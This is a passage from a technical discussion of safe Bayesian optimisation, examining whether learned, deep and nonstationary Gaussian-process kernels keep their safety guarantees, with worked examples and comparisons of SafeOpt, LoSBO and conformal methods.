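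This test is strict. When only one reading remains, it has to fall inside the 80 per cent interval, about 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean, so even a correctly calibrated model would fail one such check in five. The test also suits safe exploration unusually well. If the data come from earlier safe searches, later readings tend to be farther from the starting point, so the test checks the error bars just beyond the earlier readings.

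Each check requires fitting many Gaussian processes, so the team designed a search that needs few checks. The average standard deviation and the share of passed checks rise with the amplitude and fall with the lengthscale. If one pair of parameters fails, the search can therefore discard every pair with a longer lengthscale and a smaller amplitude. The link between a longer lengthscale and fewer passed checks is an empirical rule with occasional exceptions.

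The fallback is still a stationary kernel, and one sharp drop in the earlier data can make its error bars very wide. Suppose an earlier machine gave readings of 1 at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and then −1 at 0.3. With an amplitude of 1, the kernel passes the last check only if its lengthscale is at most about 0.06. With a lengthscale of 0.2, it needs an amplitude of at least 7. Either choice widens the error bars on the plateau too. The learned prior can do better by widening the error bars where earlier machines failed, but only with enough data sets to outweigh the fallback.

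If all the earlier searches stayed on the plateau, the checks include no data from a cliff, and a long lengthscale can pass them. The method also assumes that the safety functions of the new machine and the earlier ones are all random draws from the same process. A fault or design change that moves the cliff breaks this assumption, and the change can't be detected from the plateau readings.

Rothfuss and colleagues tested the priors in safe optimisation, on benchmark functions and on a high-precision motion system. They report that existing safe algorithms needed significantly fewer experiments with these priors, with no loss of safety. This is the most relevant evidence for any of these repairs, because the others have been tested only on prediction, not on safety decisions. It supports the whole procedure, including the strict choice of fallback, but doesn't show that the neural-network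 kernel would be safe on its own.

### Learning a prior from a theory

If no earlier machines exist, a simulation can supply the pretraining data instead, as in the retina study by Zakirov and Tkačik. Replacing their pretrained network with a random one, or removing it, made the predictions significantly worse, so pretraining on simulated cells helped.

They also examined the error bars for the cell that both models fitted best. With 1,400 readings, a squared-exponential kernel left almost no uncertainty near the data, while the theory-informed kernel kept an interval wide enough to cover much of the scatter. The wider interval improves prediction, but it describes uncertainty among the readings, and a safety rule depends on the uncertainty beyond them. They tested the method on one biological system, which they list as a limitation.

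One of their tools could be useful for safety. To measure how well the theory fits each cell, they mixed the learned kernel with an ordinary one:

$$k(x,x') = b\,k_{\text{learned}}(x,x') + (1-b)\,k_{\text{ordinary}}(x,x').$$

On simulated cells, the share $b$ chosen by marginal likelihood had a correlation of 0.88 with a separate measure of how closely each cell followed the theory.

Mixing also limits the damage from a collapsed network. Suppose the learned kernel gives every pair of settings a correlation of 1, and the ordinary kernel is a Matérn-3/2 with lengthscale 0.2. With $b = 0.5$ and one reading of 1 at 0, the correlation between 0 and 0.3 is 0.63 and the lower bound at 0.3 is −0.91, so the rule forbids the step to 0.3. After further readings at 0.1 and 0.2, the lower bound is 0.03 and the rule just permits the step. Reducing $b$ to 0.4 lowers the bound to −0.07.

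The engineer would have to fix $b$ in advance. On a plateau, the marginal likelihood is greater for the kernel with higher correlations, so fitting $b$ to the readings would push it towards the collapsed network.

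## What is left of the safety guarantee when the kernel varies or is learned?

The confidence theorem also covers nonstationary kernels, such as a Gibbs kernel or one built with an input warp or a neural network with frozen weights. The engineer must fix the kernel before taking any readings and know a bound $B$ on the safety function's RKHS norm under that kernel. Fitting the kernel to the same readings violates the first condition, so the proof no longer applies. Training it on separate data meets that condition, but the engineer still needs a value for $B$, which is harder to justify for a learned kernel than for an ordinary one.

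### A kernel fixed in advance

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the readings, $\mu(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,y_i$, where the weights $a_i(x)$ depend on the kernel and the measured settings. Each reading is the true value $g(x_i)$ plus noise $\varepsilon_i$, so the model's error has two parts:

$$g(x)-\mu(x) = \underbrace{g(x)-\sum_i a_i(x)\,g(x_i)}_{\text{interpolation error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_i a_i(x)\,\varepsilon_i}_{\text{noise}}.$$

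As in the noise-free case, the interpolation error is at most $\|g\|\,\sigma(x)$ for any valid kernel, with $\|g\|$ measured in that kernel's norm. The theorem bounds the noise part using the tails of the noise and the kernel matrix. Neither step assumes that the covariance depends only on the difference between two inputs.

Fiedler and colleagues use a version of the theorem whose multiplier an engineer can compute from the kernel matrix:

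$$\beta_n = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(\mathbf{I}+\tfrac1\lambda\mathbf{K}_n\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

This also works for non-stationary kernels, but it does not penalise overcorrelation. With three readings, $R = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the term added to $B$ is 4.5 if the kernel treats the settings as independent and 3.4 if it treats them as identical. An overcorrelated kernel therefore reduces both the standard deviation and the multiplier, and only a larger $B$ can make up for this.

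Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly allow learned features. Their algorithm models a robot's dynamics with a Gaussian process and keeps the expected cost of every episode below a limit. The guarantees cover common kernels applied to any feature map that is bounded and Lipschitz, meaning its slope is capped. A map that sends every setting to the same point meets both conditions, so the conditions do not rule out feature collapse. Protection against it has to come from the assumption that the kernel is known and that the error in the initial dynamics model has a norm of at most a known $B$.

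### Fitting the kernel to the same readings

The theorem holds even if the engineer chooses each setting after seeing the earlier readings, because the noise in the next reading is still unpredictable. But a kernel fitted to all the readings depends on all their noise. The weights $a_i(x)$ then depend on the same noise they multiply, so the errors need not cancel.

As an extreme example, suppose the engineer has 20 readings of the same true value, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $R$. If the fit linked an untried setting to the highest reading, the error there would average $1.87R$ instead of zero. The marginal likelihood does not specifically favor the highest reading, but a network with thousands of weights can link settings in ways that follow the noise, and the theorem does not limit the resulting error.

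Fitting the kernel also changes the norm, so a bound that is valid for one kernel may be far too small for another. Fiedler and colleagues tested such a mismatch on random functions with a norm of 10 under a Matérn kernel. They ran SafeOpt with the rigorous multiplier and $B = 10$, but made the lengthscale four times too long. They report safety violations in 12.57 per cent of runs, when the permitted failure rate was 1 per cent. They also report 943 violations in 10,000 runs for the worst function. That is 9.43 per cent, which is lower than the average, so at least one figure must be wrong, but both are far above the permitted rate.

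An engineer can still use the readings to choose from a fixed list of kernels, such as the Beta warps that Augustinsson and Bridges used. With $M$ kernels, replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/M$ makes all $M$ bands contain the function at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the guarantee holds for whichever kernel the engineer chooses. For an information gain of 5, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a list of 100 kernels raises the part of the multiplier that does not involve $B$ from 4.2 to 5.2. The safety function must have a norm of at most $B$ under every kernel on the list, so the engineer must leave out any that are too smooth for the cliff. This argument does not directly cover a neural network, because its weights vary continuously and give infinitely many kernels.

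### What separate data restores

If the engineer trains a network on one data set, freezes it and uses only new readings in the posterior, the kernel does not depend on the noise in those readings, and the noise part of the proof works as before. The older readings have to stay out of the posterior because the kernel has already adapted to their noise. If the engineer retrains the network halfway through a search, all readings taken up to that point also have to stay out, and each stage needs its own share of $\delta$.

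A safe explorer with only 20 or 30 readings can spare few to set aside. Data from a simulator or from earlier machines can be used instead, but they do not bound the norm. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* points out that the meta-learned priors for safe optimisation described earlier have no formal safety guarantee.

If the readings have no noise, the error has no noise term, and the bound $\|g\|\,\sigma(x)$ holds even for a kernel fitted to the same data. The guarantee then depends only on whether $B$ is large enough for the fitted kernel.

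### The norm under a learned kernel

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use an inequality that shows what collapse does to the norm. For any two settings,

$$|g(x)-g(x')| \le \|g\|\,d_k(x,x'), \qquad d_k(x,x')^2 = k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x').$$

If a network gives two settings identical features, $d_k$ between them is zero, so every function with a finite norm has the same value at both. If the safety function is 1 at one setting and −1 at the other, therefore, no finite $B$ exists and the theorem does not apply.

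When the features are close but not identical, the norm is finite but large. In the running example, the true value is 1 at $x = 0$ and −1 at $x = 0.3$. The table uses a squared-exponential kernel with amplitude 1 on the features and one noise-free reading at $x = 0$.

| Distance between the two features, in lengthscales | Correlation | Standard deviation at 0.3 | Smallest possible norm |
|---|---|---|---|
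| 0.7 | 0.783 | 0.622 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.956 | 0.293 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.010 | 200 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none is finite |

As the features move together, the standard deviation shrinks and the required norm grows to match. With a valid $B$, the lower bound at 0.3 would be −1 or less in every row with a finite norm, and the rule would forbid the step. Keeping an old $B$ is dangerous. Suppose the engineer chooses $B = 5$ because it suits the warp in the top row. If training then moves the features to 0.1 apart, the lower bound is $0.995 - 5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ and the rule permits the step.

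The engineer cannot determine the correct norm from the plateau, because the norm depends on the value at 0.3. A stationary kernel at least lets the engineer convert a guess about how steep the drop is into a norm, but with a neural network the same drop can have a norm of 3 or 200, depending on how the weights place the features.

A large norm can also make an algorithm impractical. Vignola and colleagues draw random dynamics models from the prior and require the robot's policy to be safe under all of them. Their proof requires enough samples that, with probability $1-\delta$, at least one is close to the truth. For a single output, the proof requires at least about $e^{B^2/2}\ln(1/\delta)$ samples, and more for a closer match. With $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 20 samples for $B = 2$ but more than $10^{22}$ for $B = 10$. They acknowledge that the number can be large and find that far fewer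 samples are enough in practice.

### Error bounds for deep kernels

The most direct attempt to give deep kernels a guarantee comes from control engineering. In *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) learned a system's dynamics with a deep kernel, then computed a control strategy for a task such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. They divided the state space into regions and bounded the probability of moving from each region to every other. In a two-dimensional demonstration, they trained the network on 1,000 samples and used 100 for the predictions.

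Their guarantee assumes that the true dynamics are a random draw from the Gaussian process. With a deep kernel, this means assuming that the network describes the system correctly before the predictions begin. They warn that a poorly trained network may underestimate the uncertainty.

Two years later, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, replaced the random draw with a fixed function whose norm is at most a known $B$. They also assume independent data collected in advance and noise that averages zero and never exceeds a known size $E$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ at any given setting, the error is then at most

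$$\sigma(x)\sqrt{B^2-c} \;+\; E\,\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}\,\Big(\sum_i a_i(x)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The number $c$ is the part of the squared norm that the readings must already account for, and a standard optimisation routine can compute it. Replacing the second term with $E\sum_i|a_i(x)|$ gives a deterministic bound, which holds even under the worst possible noise.

The team tested both bounds on four simulated systems with noise of up to 0.1, or 0.2 for the system with five inputs. The table gives averages over 10,000 test points with $\delta = 0.05$.

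| System | Kernel | True error | Probabilistic bound | Deterministic bound | Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 inputs | Squared exponential | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 7.53 |
| | Deep | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 3.66 |
| Nonlinear, 2 inputs | Squared exponential | 0.09 | 0.94 | 1.23 | 9.29 |
| | Deep | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 4.75 |
| Simple car, 3 inputs | Squared exponential | 0.10 | 1.13 | 1.96 | 13.67 |
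| | Deep | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 4.32 |
| Car, 5 inputs | Squared exponential | 0.51 | 5.60 | 10.33 | 22.63 |
| | Deep | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.48 | 6.82 |

The deep kernel cuts the probabilistic bound to between a quarter and a twelfth of its size under the squared-exponential kernel. Much of this gain depends on using the same $B$ for both kernels. Reed and colleagues argue that a deep kernel need not increase the norm, because it correlates the data more effectively and so its smallest value over the domain should be at least as large as the base kernel's. They do not prove this, and it does not always hold. In the running example, moving the features of the inputs 0 and 0.3 from 0.3 to 0.1 lengthscales apart raises the correlation but triples the minimum norm.

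The argument is more plausible for their networks, which they trained to predict the safety function itself. If a network's output equalled that function, the features of 0 and 0.3 would be 1 and −1, and the minimum norm would be only 1.5. In the two-dimensional linear test, they trained the network on 1,000 samples, but a safe explorer has no samples from beyond the edge, where the network's output would have to change.

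They then used the deep-kernel bounds to certify two systems, an inverted pendulum and a linear system with four state variables. A *barrier function* gives every state a non-negative score, which is at most $\eta$ in every starting state and at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected score rises by at most $c_V$ per step, the system stays safe for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-(\eta + c_V N)$.

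| Bound on the model's error | Pendulum, one step | Linear system, one step | Pendulum, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic, 95 per cent confidence | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Deterministic | 0.923 | 0.827 | 0.23 |
| Earlier deterministic bound by Hashimoto and colleagues | 0.499 | 0.749 | 0 |

The 0.23 follows from the formula and the published one-step result. With Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound, the certified probability was zero after three steps on both systems.

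The 95 per cent confidence applies to one state at a time, but a barrier certificate requires the error bound to hold at all states together, as does a safety rule that searches many settings for one that passes. Dividing $\delta$ by 100 to cover 100 candidate settings would make the noise term 1.5 times as large. The probabilistic bound also requires weights that do not depend on the noise. A safe explorer breaks this condition because it chooses settings in response to earlier readings. Predicting from part of the network's training data, which Reed and colleagues suggest when samples are plentiful, breaks it too. The deterministic bound still holds in both cases, provided that $B$ is valid for the kernel that training produced.

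### Estimating the norm from the readings

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm during the search instead of asking the engineer for it. After each experiment, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings up to noise and computes the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms as outliers and uses the largest remaining one as $B$. A small neural network can raise this value but not lower it. With their settings, they can be 99 per cent confident that a whole run is safe with probability at least 89 per cent.

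The guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution the true function comes from, so the assumption amounts to a prior on the function. A function with a cliff could easily violate it. In their experiments with the Matérn-3/2 kernel, the random functions typically have a norm of about 13 before the algorithm adjusts them to the readings, whereas a drop from 1 to −1 within a tenth of a lengthscale requires a norm of at least 28, as calculated earlier.

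Estimating the norm separately over subregions makes the method more useful for uneven functions. Tokmak and colleagues expect the largest norms in unsafe areas. For example, a system that multiplies its state by 0.9999 at every step is stable, but raising the factor to 1.0001 makes it eventually diverge. To avoid applying one large norm everywhere, their algorithm draws several cubes of increasing size around each measured setting and estimates a norm for each cube. In the middle of a plateau, the small local norm allows faster exploration.

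The difficulty returns at the edge, where a cube of width 0.2 around $x = 0.2$ contains the whole drop in the running example, but both of the engineer's readings inside it are 1. The guarantee also applies to each cube separately, so the chance that all the estimates are high enough may be lower than for a single cube.

In a test on 200 random functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm only twice. However, those functions came from the same kind of generator as the algorithm's own random functions, so they largely satisfied its main assumption by design. The algorithm had no safety violations in six simulated robot tasks or in 30 trials on a real pendulum, while SafeOpt with too small a norm had frequent violations in simulation.

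Tokmak and colleagues also ran the algorithm with kernels that differed from the one used to generate the test function. The algorithm stayed safe, but they say that no theoretical guarantee covers this case. They tested only a single one-dimensional function, so the result is weak evidence about a learned kernel. A collapsed network would be harder to detect, because every random function is a sum of kernel functions from the same kernel. If the network gives the inputs 0.1 and 0.3 the same feature, each of the 1,000 functions has the same value at both inputs, and none can represent the drop between them.

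### A slope cap instead of a norm

The slope-cap algorithm by Fiedler and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is called LoSBO. With a cap $L$ on the slope and a bound $E$ on the size of the noise, a reading $y$ at $x$ certifies a setting $x'$ if

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the settings. The true value at $x$ is at least $y - E$, and it can fall by at most $L\,d(x,x')$ on the way to $x'$. If both bounds are correct, every trial is safe with certainty.

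An engineer can therefore refit a deep kernel after every reading without affecting safety, since a bad kernel can only make the search less efficient.

Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with versions of SafeOpt on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, doing 10,000 runs on each function. The table gives percentages.

| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
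|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ | 3.16 | 0.86 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

Even with the correct norm, SafeOpt failed to start in almost a third of the runs, while LoSBO nearly always started and was always safe. But Fiedler and colleagues set the slope cap only 10 per cent above each function's measured maximum slope. They suggest deriving the cap from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, which will rarely be so precise. The test functions also had no long flat region ending in a steep drop, where a cap high enough for the drop would slow the search across the flat region.

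The proof works for any measure of distance, so an engineer can combine LoSBO with an input warp. Suppose the engineer knows that the safety function's slope is at most 1 up to $x = 0.2$ and at most 20 beyond it. The engineer can encode this with a warp that has those slopes and a slope cap of 1 in the warped space. A noise-free reading of 1 at $x = 0$ then certifies every setting from −1 to 0.24, whereas a single cap of 20 on the original input would certify only settings within 0.05. If the drop is a straight line, the true value at 0.24 is 0.2, which is safe. This gives a non-stationary safety rule without a norm bound, but the engineer has to know where the function can become steep.

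### Limiting the rate of violations

An engineer who cannot justify a norm or a slope cap can accept a weaker promise. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* limits the share of unsafe trials:

$$\frac{\text{number of unsafe trials}}{T} \le \alpha,$$

where $T$ is the total number of trials and the user chooses $\alpha$ above zero. If the safety readings have no noise, the limit holds with certainty. With noisy readings, it holds with a probability that the user chooses, provided that the user can bound how often large noise occurs. In both cases, it holds for any safety function and any kernel, including a collapsed deep kernel.

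With 30 trials and $\alpha = 0.1$, the guarantee permits three unsafe trials, and the first could destroy the machine. The method becomes more cautious only in response to violations, so successful trials on a plateau do not make it more cautious before it reaches the cliff. If $\alpha$ were small enough to permit no unsafe trials, the method could never leave the initial safe set, because without any assumption about the function, every untried setting might be unsafe.
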